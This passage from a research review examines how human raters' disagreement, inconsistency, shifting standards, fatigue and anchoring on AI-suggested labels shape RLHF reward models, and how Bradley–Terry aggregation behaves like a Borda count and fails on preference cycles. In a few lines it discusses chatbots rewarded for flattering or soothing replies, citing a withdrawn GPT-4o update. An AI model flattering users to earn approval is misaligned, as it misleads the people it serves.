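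The psychiatrists saw only one message and one reply, with no patient history, age, tone of voice or later conversation. Expert B pointed out that raters had to imagine the person receiving the reply and might each imagine someone different. Some of the disagreement may come from these differences, and a case history could reduce it. However, raters in AI training projects often have no case history either, so the low agreement is still relevant to how developers collect feedback.

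Finally, each of the three raters took a different approach, so we cannot tell whether other culturally oriented psychiatrists would score like Expert C. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so we cannot measure how much their own scores for the same reply would vary. The study shows that experts can train together and still apply different standards. It did not test whether a clearer rubric and a more detailed case would reduce their disagreement.

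### Age, gender, ethnicity and culture

With more raters, researchers can check whether people from the same group judge alike. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset* for this purpose. People had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and raters judged its last reply in each conversation. One part of the dataset has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 people in the United States. The other has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India.

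Agreement among the raters was low. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.24 for the 350 conversations. The raters' majority label differed from an in-house safety expert's label on 34% of them. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" on 30% of all the conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%.

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed both parts of DICES. In their opening example, a person says they are going to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the gap.

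This difference is large, but it comes from 48 people rating one hand-picked conversation. A gap this wide would probably appear by chance in a few of the 350 conversations even if there were no real difference between the two groups. Raters also disagreed considerably within each group. Based on the published percentages, whether a rater was Black or White accounts for only about 11% of the variance in whether these 48 raters said "unsafe".

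Across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of ethnicity or gender alone, but combinations of the two mattered more. They estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to withhold a "safe" rating. The first estimate depends on a small group, since the data include only 24 East Asian raters of any gender. The paper also reports a strong age effect but contradicts itself on the direction. According to the text, each older age group gave about 35% fewer "safe" ratings, but according to a chart caption, "unsafe" ratings fall with age.

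Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, measured how much of the variation in raters' strictness such characteristics explain in eight safety datasets, including DICES. Their basic statistical model estimates how strict each rater is in general and how unsafe each item seems. They then added the raters' age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, which accounted for 5.25% of the variance in strictness on average and 7.41% for the 990 DICES conversations. Cultural zones, which group countries by historical background and answers to an international values survey, accounted for a further 4.64% on average, although they clearly improved the model in only six datasets. Roughly nine-tenths of the variance in strictness therefore remained among raters with the same recorded characteristics.

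Two groups could be equally strict overall but object to different things, and the 5.25% would not show this. Saakyan and colleagues therefore also looked for items that only one of four broad cultural groups would probably consider unsafe. These made up roughly 10% of items in most of the datasets. One was an online comment asking how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would take to "wise up". All five raters from countries with more traditional values found it harmful, and none of the eight from more secular countries did. The 10% is a rough estimate, because a cultural group needed only three raters per item to count, and a stricter cut-off reduced the share to about 3%.

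*Modeling Annotator Disagreement* likewise found that demographics predicted DICES ratings only weakly, although age was a strong predictor in a dataset about toxic comments. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, finds that group identity matters most for socially charged judgements and does not consistently explain differences on tasks such as judging word similarity. It warns against predicting one person's labels from their group. A developer who recruits one rater from each group therefore samples very little of the disagreement.

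### Noise or information?

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling in *The Consensus Trap*. They argue that disagreement should be treated as information, and that statistical methods which treat raters as faulty sensors mistake differences in perspective for errors. They cite evidence that raters are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. Those raters may notice something that others miss, and a majority vote can discard their judgement. Oesterling and colleagues found signs of this in DICES, where most demographic groups considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority called safe.

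Munir and colleagues also give reasons to distrust agreement between raters. Workers who fear losing pay may give the answer they think the client wants, and people who check machine-suggested labels tend to confirm them, so raters could agree perfectly without giving their honest opinions.

But there is also direct evidence of careless work. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters (15%) for signs such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, and the contractor from the first section admitted to choosing at random. Poor instructions also contribute to disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues found DICES raters who called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. In BeaverTails, agreement rose by more than 20 percentage points after the researchers improved the criteria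 and answered workers' questions.

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes a dataset of AI-generated images in which an average of 4.09 out of five experts gave the same safety rating, while demographic groups of crowd workers agreed much less with one another. Clearer guidelines may well explain some of that difference. But experts who follow the same guidelines may agree because they share the assumptions behind them, so the lower agreement among crowd workers does not show that they were careless.

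Decisions about which raters to exclude can also distort the data before the analysis begins. Homan and colleagues treated an unusually high rate of disagreement with others as one sign that a rater was unreliable. They checked each flagged rater by hand, but this rule is more likely to flag sincere people with rare views. Oesterling and colleagues describe using ratings from all 123 people, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had flagged. Some of the personal "safety policies" they describe could therefore come from people who barely read the conversations.

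Aroyo and colleagues say that researchers need better ways to separate sincere differences from noise. The evidence shows that some disagreement is noise and some is meaningful, but the data don't yet support claims that most of it is either one.

### How to tell the causes apart

Response times and repeated answers are the easiest evidence of inattention to collect, but they can mislead. Expert C gave 92% of replies the same score for boundaries, which an automated check could easily flag as inattention. Only the interview showed that the expert was deliberately applying a standard.

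A better way to test whether unclear tasks cause disagreement is to vary the instructions. A developer could randomly divide new raters into two groups and give one the original wording and the other a clearer version. For DICES, the clearer version might state in bold that only the last reply counts. If the raters given the clearer version disagree less, the wording was part of the cause. The clearer version should not tell raters which answer to give in disputed cases, because they could then agree just by following the instructions.

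Another approach looks for a pattern in one person's dissent. Oesterling and colleagues train a small model on each rater's labels to find rules, such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject". They then compare these with rules learned from the experts' labels. Some raters objected when the chatbot deflected a harmful remark without challenging it, and others objected when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions did not clearly cover either case.

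If rules can predict a person's answers to new items, that is evidence against carelessness, because random clicking should not be predictable. It is not evidence that raters hold different values, because a rater who always judges the user's message by mistake is just as predictable as one with a firm moral view.

Researchers can also ask raters for their reasons. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) had 30 crowd workers judge the fairness of short texts, mark the words that influenced them and explain which parts of their background felt relevant. Their explanations were much richer than a list of demographic categories, but the exercise took 32 minutes on average and led some workers to change their view. Stated reasons can also be wrong. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often cannot accurately report how they reached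 a decision, and this caution also applies to the psychiatrists' interviews.

Replication would be the most convincing evidence of a group difference. Researchers could name the conversations on which they expect two groups to differ, then recruit new raters from both. If the gap over "the lynching tree" appeared again, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers could test a single rater by showing the same item again later, since a careless answer is more likely to change than a settled conviction.

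## Does the same person judge the same way in another context?

Within-rater consistency is the extent to which one person judges the same or an equivalent item the same way on another occasion. It can be measured by showing a rater the same item again later. When two raters disagree, a developer can ask whose view the system should follow. But a rater who scores the same cup handover 8 on Monday and 3 on Thursday may not have a settled view to follow.

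### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers barely correlated. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion on these issues but answered anyway, and researchers now call such answers non-attitudes. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to RLHF. They note that people may answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that survey results can change dramatically when "don't know" is an option. Christiano and colleagues let their raters decline a comparison, which serves a similar purpose.

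In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described how people often form a preference while they are answering a question, using whatever considerations come to mind. These constructed preferences reflect things the person cares about, but the question affects which of those things they think of. People may choose A over B but give B the higher score when they rate the two on a scale. They also choose differently when they read that 90% of patients survive than when they read that 10% die. The same rater could therefore favour the slow handover when comparing the two, but give the brisk one a higher score when rating them separately.

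People's votes can also depend on how a chatbot delivers its answer, as they did in *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of response time and streaming. How long the answer took did not affect votes in that study.

The Bradley–Terry model can account for some of this variation. If someone picks A in 75% of contexts, the model represents this as a moderate preference, with a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this can be reasonable for constructed preferences. They object to it when the person has no preference, or when the answer depends on something the system should not learn, such as the order of the options.

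### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a prompt is on a scale from 0 to 100.

To find similar prompts, the researchers used a small language model that converts a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They compared these lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

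| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum similarity | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's own rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The median PRISM rater was thus inconsistent on more than half of their similar pairs, even though only 19.9% of all similar pairs were inconsistent. This can happen if a few consistent people supplied most of the pairs. Someone who rates the same greeting ten times produces 45 pairs, which count heavily in the overall 19.9% but affect only one of the individual rates used to find the median. Many of the other individual rates are probably based on very few pairs.

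The percentages also depend on the 15-point threshold, which Ghafouri and colleagues chose because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. If those shifts followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% would exceed one standard deviation no matter how steady the raters were.

The best evidence is a set of 44 PRISM cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by probable cause:

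- They called 25 cases (57%) non-attitudes. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions, and scored it 10, 50 and 100.
- They attributed 14 (32%) to constructed preferences. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
- They put 4 (9%) down to faults in the rating process, such as not reading the reply. A chatbot that merely repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1.
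- They saw 1 (2%) as a sincere but unsettled view, on whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement.

These are shares of the contradictions, not of all ratings, and they partly follow from the definitions. The researchers called a contradiction a non-attitude when they could see no plausible basis for a preference about the content. That definition almost guarantees their finding that every contradiction about generic content, such as greetings, was a non-attitude. But people can have opinions about greetings, and may tire of a cheerful line that they first found friendly.

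### Do similar prompts deserve similar scores?

A rater may judge two similar items differently because the items differ in a way that matters. This could explain much of the PRISM figure. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but the replies were also identical in only 65. In the other 71 pairs, the rater may have preferred one reply to the other.

The same reply can deserve different scores in different conversations. In a conversation about slavery, a user asked a chatbot whether it wanted to change the topic, and it said that would be best. The same person scored this reply 90 and 59. Whether it was right to change the subject depends on what the user and the chatbot had already said.

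The objection is stronger still for PluriHarms, where the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of these pairs meant the same thing, and that in the other four, one prompt was more harmful and should score higher. By their own breakdown, about 82 of the 240 inconsistencies came from the equivalent pairs, and another 31 were large gaps in the wrong direction. That leaves roughly 127, more than half, where the rater gave the more harmful prompt the higher score, as the researchers expected. (The same breakdown lists 255 moderate gaps in the expected direction, which cannot be right if there were only 240 inconsistencies in total.)

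The equivalent pairs are the fairer test. Of 281 observations, 29% showed a gap of more than 15 points and 16.7% a gap of more than 30. One person gave a score of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to the wording, but a single pair of scores cannot rule out a slip with the rating scale. Still, gaps of more than 30 points in a sixth of cases are too common to dismiss.

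### Removing inconsistent raters

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Keeping the inconsistent raters therefore made the combined judgement more lenient, whereas random error would have cancelled out.

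The stricter verdicts may not be more accurate. Someone who scores almost everything between 90 and 100 cannot produce a 15-point gap, so a consistency measure can favour strict raters who barely distinguish between prompts. A smaller panel would also flip some close votes by chance, so the 18.6% needs to be compared with the effect of removing the same number of raters at random. Developers who filter this way might remove noise, lenient raters or both.

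Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. They also found that raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so developers could not screen for it in advance. But they could repeat a small share of items and measure it directly:

Consistency = repeated items scored within 15 points of the first score / all repeated items

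This would not detect every problem. A person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" could be consistent without answering the question the developer meant to ask.

### Rising standards

A person's judgement can also change gradually as they get used to better systems. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. On this website, people compare answers from two unnamed models and can choose either answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. All the votes studied were on pairs of models whose versions had not changed.

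When the same two models were compared, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in 2023 and at least 50 later in 2024. The share rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

New voters do not fully explain the rise in "both are bad" votes. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters for at least a month, and within this group the share of such votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. When they compared the same voter's verdicts on the same pair of models, it rose by 2.30 points a month. The log identifies a voter by network address, so some "voters" may be several people sharing a connection. Newcomers also became harsher. A person's first vote on a given pair was 11.6 points more likely to be "both are bad" in August 2024 than in May 2023, which suggests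 that people had raised their standards by using AI elsewhere.

The trend does not seem to come from questions becoming harder. The public log contains no text, but it records features such as language, difficulty and whether the prompt involved code. The trend hardly changed when Chen and colleagues adjusted for these, and it was still 1.30 points a month for easy questions in English. Seeing a strong model in one vote did not make people harsher in the next, so the change seems to come from longer experience.

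People's preferences between answers were much more stable than their judgments of whether an answer was acceptable. During 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen in the first months of the data, when there were few votes. Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model in which a voter rejects both answers if the better one falls below a personal threshold. When the threshold rises, more answers fail, but the voter can still tell which is better. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings collected over a year may therefore mix different standards, and an unchanged chatbot will appear to get worse if those standards rise.

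One remedy is to keep showing raters some models that never change. Chen and colleagues used the votes on other pairs to estimate each month's overall shift, then subtracted it from the votes on a given model. This reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### Feedback that depends on the learner's progress

People may also adjust their standards to the learner they are teaching. A parent praises a toddler, but not a ten-year-old, for carrying a cup across the room. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people treat artificial learners this way.

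Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal on a grid without crossing certain squares. In earlier rounds, the dog behaved badly for some participants and acceptably or well for others. In the final round, every dog took the same acceptable but roundabout route. People gave this route more positive feedback if their dog had behaved badly before than if it had behaved well.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action:

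A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward a learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its usual policy. V(s) is the total reward it can expect if it follows its usual policy from situation s onward. The advantage is therefore positive when an action is better than the learner's usual behaviour.

Suppose a careful approach with the cup is worth 8 points and a lunge is worth 2. A beginner robot that lunges nine times out of ten averages 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8, or 2.6 points, so a careful approach has an advantage of 5.4 over its average. An expert robot that lunges only once in 20 attempts averages 7.7 points, so the same approach has an advantage of only 0.3. A mediocre approach worth 5 points would earn the beginner praise (+2.4) and the expert criticism (−2.7).

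This causes trouble for a system that treats feedback as a fixed reward. As the robot improves, praise for the careful approach falls from 5.4 to 0.3, and the system may conclude that the approach has become worse and abandon it. MacGlashan and colleagues developed an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) to avoid this. It uses the feedback, f, to change the policy directly:

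change in policy settings = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here α is the learning rate, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes that action more likely. Praise moves the policy in that direction, criticism moves it the opposite way, and silence leaves it unchanged. When the trainer praises the robot less because it has mastered the motion, learning slows but the robot does not unlearn the motion. The researchers also used COACH to teach several behaviours to a physical robot.

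Comparisons avoid much of this problem. If a rater compares two actions by the same robot in the same situation, V(s) is the same for both and cancels out, leaving the difference between their Q values. This resembles the Chatbot Arena result, where a rising standard affected "both are bad" votes much more than the choice of winner. Comparisons do not help when the context pushes the rater towards one option, as it might when the rater is distressed or sees a suggested answer.

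### Fatigue and distress

Tiredness, stress or hours of disturbing material might change what a rater prefers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a way to check for this but does not measure any such effect. It focuses on distress and suggests that raters under sustained strain may favour replies that comfort the user immediately and postpone advice.

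Their main argument is that more ratings would not remove such a bias. Let p₀ be the usual probability that raters prefer the comforting reply, f the share of ratings given under strain, and δ the change that strain causes. The average preference is then

p = p₀ + f × δ

Suppose, for illustration, that p₀ is 0.5, a fifth of ratings come from people under strain, and strain adds 0.15. The average then rises to 0.53, which gives the comforting reply an extra 0.12 points of reward under the Bradley–Terry model. Training can magnify this difference. For an ideal policy, it multiplies the odds of the comforting reply relative to the other one by exp(0.12/τ), where τ is the strength of the drift penalty from the first section. With τ at 0.1, the odds would more than triple.

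Shared working conditions can also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements in the same group. The variance of the average is then 20.9 times (1 + 199 × 0.1) what it would be with independent raters, so the 1,000 people provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

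A developer could check whether a rater's preference for comforting replies grows as the share of distressing prompts in a session rises. The test would have to account for topic, changes to the instructions and new versions of the model. It would also need a timestamp and rater ID for each judgement, but public datasets often lack the IDs. Outsiders can only look for signs in a finished chatbot's replies, but a very comforting tone might just be what the developer wanted.

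Most evidence of psychological strain among data workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Some of the same contractors may also rank chatbot answers, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no direct evidence that strain changed those rankings.

### Labels suggested by a machine

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) provides direct evidence that people change their answers when software suggests one. In the study, 410 crowd workers gave more than 7,000 labels in subjective tasks, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made them more confident but not faster. The workers often accepted the suggestions, and the overall mix of labels moved towards the model's. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

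The tasks were subjective, so we cannot say that the labels became worse, but they became less useful as independent human judgements. Language models scored much higher against the assisted labels than against labels from workers who had seen no suggestions. A developer who used the assisted labels as ground truth might think that the model matched human opinion, when the model had partly shaped that opinion.

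In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports, a task with right answers. They told everyone that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them and planted errors. Each person checked ten figures, and the analysis covers the last seven.

People caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers, but only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the reporting rules. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. This group rejected fewer figures, presumably because accepting one took less work. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was about the same (68%, against 66% for the others). A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, and neither did whether the first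 three figures were all correct or all wrong.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views missed more errors than sceptics did, but also rejected fewer correct figures. This is a correlation, so it does not show that a change in attitude would make someone more careful.

Everyone in this experiment saw a suggestion and believed it came from an AI. The results therefore cannot show how people would have done unaided, or whether they would have treated the same figure differently if they thought a colleague had supplied it. To test the effect of the AI label, researchers would have to show identical suggestions and randomly vary the stated source. Beck and colleagues review earlier research in which some people relied too much on automated advice, while others lost trust in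 an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it was still more accurate than people.

Munir and colleagues warn that raters tend to confirm suggested labels. This tendency matters for averages as well as for agreement. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that errors in machine-assisted labelling tend to be more systematic than those in purely human labelling, so averaging removes less of them.

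Cox reports that contractors lost their jobs on OpenAI projects for letting AI do their work. A rater who copies a chatbot's answer adds no judgement of their own. Cox does not establish how many ratings came from chatbots or whether OpenAI trained on them. Giving raters the same item twice would not necessarily expose the practice, since a chatbot may well give the same answer both times.

### Ratings given before the benefit is clear

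An attentive, independent rater can still judge too early. A person could rate Kim and colleagues' handover robot immediately, because they would already know whether the cup had arrived safely, but the value of advice or teaching may only become clear later.

Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues asked 297 people to write two professional briefs with an AI assistant for their Microsoft Research study, *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026). For the first brief, about half used a version of the assistant that asked them to specify their goals and break the task into parts before it drafted anything, while the others used an ordinary chat window. Everyone used the ordinary chat window for the second brief.

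The planning questions slightly improved the first briefs, by 0.09 points on a four-point scale according to an AI judge. Human raters who read 107 of the briefs saw a larger benefit. Yet people who had answered the questions rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale. They had spent about 28 minutes on the brief, versus 16 for the others, and found the work more demanding.

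They gave this rating before some of the benefits appeared. Their second briefs were also slightly better, even though they no longer had the planning questions and took no longer than the other group. Three days later, 65% of them could recall the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the other group. The recall result is less certain because only about half of the participants answered the follow-up survey.

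The experiment shows that immediate ratings can be higher for the less useful version. If a developer used these ratings as a reward, the assistant would learn to stop asking the planning questions. The experiment does not show that anyone changed their mind, because different people used the two versions and nobody rated the assistant again later.

Another paper titled *Position* (2026), on chatbots and well-being, argues that ordinary preference labels have the same weakness. A rater who judges a single session may reward an agreeable, soothing reply even if disagreement would have helped the user more. The paper does not measure this effect, but when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, it said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

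Developers could wait and ask users again, but this is slow, and many would not reply. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a quicker substitute called hindsight simulation. Suppose a chatbot wrongly assures a customer that a laptop can run a program. The customer may be pleased right after the chat. In hindsight simulation, the customer decides whether to buy, sees a simulated result in which the program fails to run, and only then rates the advice. A language model can also play the customer. The rater no longer has to guess how the advice will turn out, so the chatbot is less likely to get a high rating by making a bad purchase sound good. However, the quality of the rating depends on the simulation, and a simulated customer who never tries to run the program would still be satisfied.

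## What does a reward model learn when its raters disagree?

Even careful, consistent raters who know how things turned out can want different things. A standard reward model still has to give each motion or answer a single score. The Bradley–Terry formula from the first section turns the raters' choices into those scores, and simple arithmetic shows what information is lost in the process.

### The same reward gap for two different groups

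Suppose 60% of judgements favour motion A over motion B. The best-fitting reward gap is the logarithm of the odds:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

This split could come from a group in which every rater finds the motions nearly equal and picks A six times out of ten, or from one in which 60% of raters are certain that A is better and 40% are certain that B is. The fitted gap is 0.41 in both cases. The difference matters to a developer because nobody in the first group would much mind which motion the robot used, while a robot that always used A would disappoint 40% of the second group.

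Repeated ratings from each person would separate the two groups, but most datasets don't include them. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier public preference datasets either had one rater per item or merged several ratings into one label. With one rater, the data show only that somebody chose A, so the reward model can pick up the disagreement only from other people's choices between similar motions.

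A forced choice also hides whether the losing answer was acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to accept or reject AI replies to 107 prompts about local issues, with three replies and three raters per prompt. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two replies were each accepted by two or more raters, so picking a single winner would discard a reply that most raters accepted.

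The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Raters accepted 65% of all replies, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more accepted replies. The raters' written reasons are better evidence that the replies reflected different but sensible viewpoints. A reward model could also give two good replies similar high scores, but a close vote between two good replies looks the same as a close vote between two bad ones, so the model has to learn the difference from other comparisons.

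### Strength of preference

Comparisons also lose information about how much each person cares. Suppose raters always choose their favourite, and value two motions as follows:

| Raters | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 0.6 | 2.0 |

B is worth more than three times as much as A on average, but raters prefer A in 60% of the comparisons, so A gets the higher reward. The wheelchair user from the handover example could easily be in the other 40%, if the slow arc bothers them far more than the brisk motion bothers anyone else.

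*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income students. If the developer trains on everyone's comparisons, the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, while poorer students lose information they badly need.

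A cleverer algorithm could not fix this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove it with two imaginary populations, in which everyone values A at 0:

- In one population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, so B's average is 1 and B is better.
- In the other, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so B's average is −1 and A is better.

In both populations, half of the comparisons favour B, so any algorithm that uses only comparisons must give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for one of them.

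This proof assumes that people always choose the option they value more. If they make more mistakes when two options are close, the rate of mistakes partly indicates how strongly they prefer one. Suppose each rater in the table above followed the Bradley–Terry formula with their own values. The 60% would choose A about 73% of the time and the 40% less than 1% of the time, so only 44% of all choices would favour A, and B would get the higher reward. But this correction is limited, because a person who values B at 5 already chooses it almost every time, and valuing it at 50 would barely change their choices. If the groups were 70% and 30% of raters, A would win again with 51% of choices, although B's average value would still be more than twice A's.

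Numerical scores do record the strength of a preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to people's values by least squares learns the average value of each option, provided raters use the scale in the same way. They also warn that it could be dangerous to let the people with the most extreme preferences decide the outcome. Comparisons limit each person's influence, which protects against exaggeration but also limits the influence of people who have a great deal at stake.

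### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

What happens with more than two options? Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training then ranks them in the same order as a Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the options and an option earns one point for every option below it. In reward learning, this is equivalent to ranking options by their average win rate:

Borda score of A = average share of raters who prefer A, taken over all the other options

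The theorem assumes that the data are unlimited, that every pair of options is equally likely to be compared, and that the reward model can give each option any score. The proof uses the fact that, in the best fit, each option's predicted win rates against all the others have the same sum as its observed win rates. An option that wins more often overall therefore needs a higher score.

This can produce odd results. In an example from the same paper, the 10% of raters who value B at 1 are among the 40% who value A at 0.

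| Option | Value to raters | Average value | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6.0 | 60% | 1.03 |
| B | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% | 1.17 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 25% | 0 |

A has the highest average value, and 60% of raters prefer it to B, and 60% prefer it to C. Yet B gets the highest reward, because 90% of raters prefer B to C. The fitted rewards even predict that B would beat A 54% of the time. (The paper gives Borda scores of 0.57 for A and 0.60 for B because it also counts a draw between each option and itself. The order is the same.)

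If the developer had left out C, A would have won. The choice of answers to compare can therefore decide which one gets the top reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of research on voting and machine learning, notes that adding near-copies of an option can also change a Borda winner. If a chatbot kept producing slight variations of C, B's average win rate would rise even if nobody's opinion changed.

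The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. Someone who wants A to win could claim to prefer C to B, which would lower B's score. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, but they do not report any raters acting on it.

The Borda order matches the order of average values under other conditions, for example when each person's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same bell curve for every option. Deviations caused by ordinary carelessness might come close to this, but those that arise when a divisive option such as A competes with a bland one such as C do not.

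Real training also does not meet the theorem's conditions. Developers compare a limited set of answers, often from the model they are training, and a neural network cannot set each answer's score independently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues about rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, such as an answer's length and politeness. With such a reward, Bradley–Terry training can rank one option above another even when every rater prefers the second. Reward models often compute their final score as a weighted sum, as Liu and colleagues explain, but training usually adjusts the features as well. Ge and colleagues' theorem shows that this failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

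### Preference cycles

Sometimes no ranking fits the majority's choices. Suppose three people rank three handovers:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

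To match a two-to-one vote, a reward gap must be ln 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps in the cycle would therefore have to add up to about 2.08. But for any set of scores,

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this argument to show that no single reward can reproduce all three votes. The best fit gives A, B and C equal scores, just as if nobody had any preference.

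If one of the three comparisons is missing from the data, the cycle disappears and one option seems to win. That option is A if the vote between C and A is missing, and B if the vote between A and B is missing. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a similar cycle to show that the policy RLHF produces can depend on which pairs the developer happened to collect.

Dong and colleagues also found that a reward model with more detailed features can have more trouble with cycles. A reward model converts each answer into a list of numerical features before scoring it. If the features cannot distinguish A from C, the model has to give them the same score. It gets that comparison wrong, but it no longer has a three-way cycle to fit. Finer features let the model distinguish the two answers, but they also expose more cycles. In tests with ratings of jokes, types of sushi and chatbot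 answers, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

The practical importance of cycles is harder to judge. Dong and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the probability of a cycle approaches 100% as the number of raters grows, but that cycle might involve only a few of the answers. Some kinds of disagreement cannot cause cycles. For example, if handovers differed only in speed, and each rater liked a handover less the further its speed was from their own ideal, an odd number of raters would never produce a majority cycle.

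### What Arrow's theorem implies

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings into a group ranking can guarantee all of the following:

- The rule works for any set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B.
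- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

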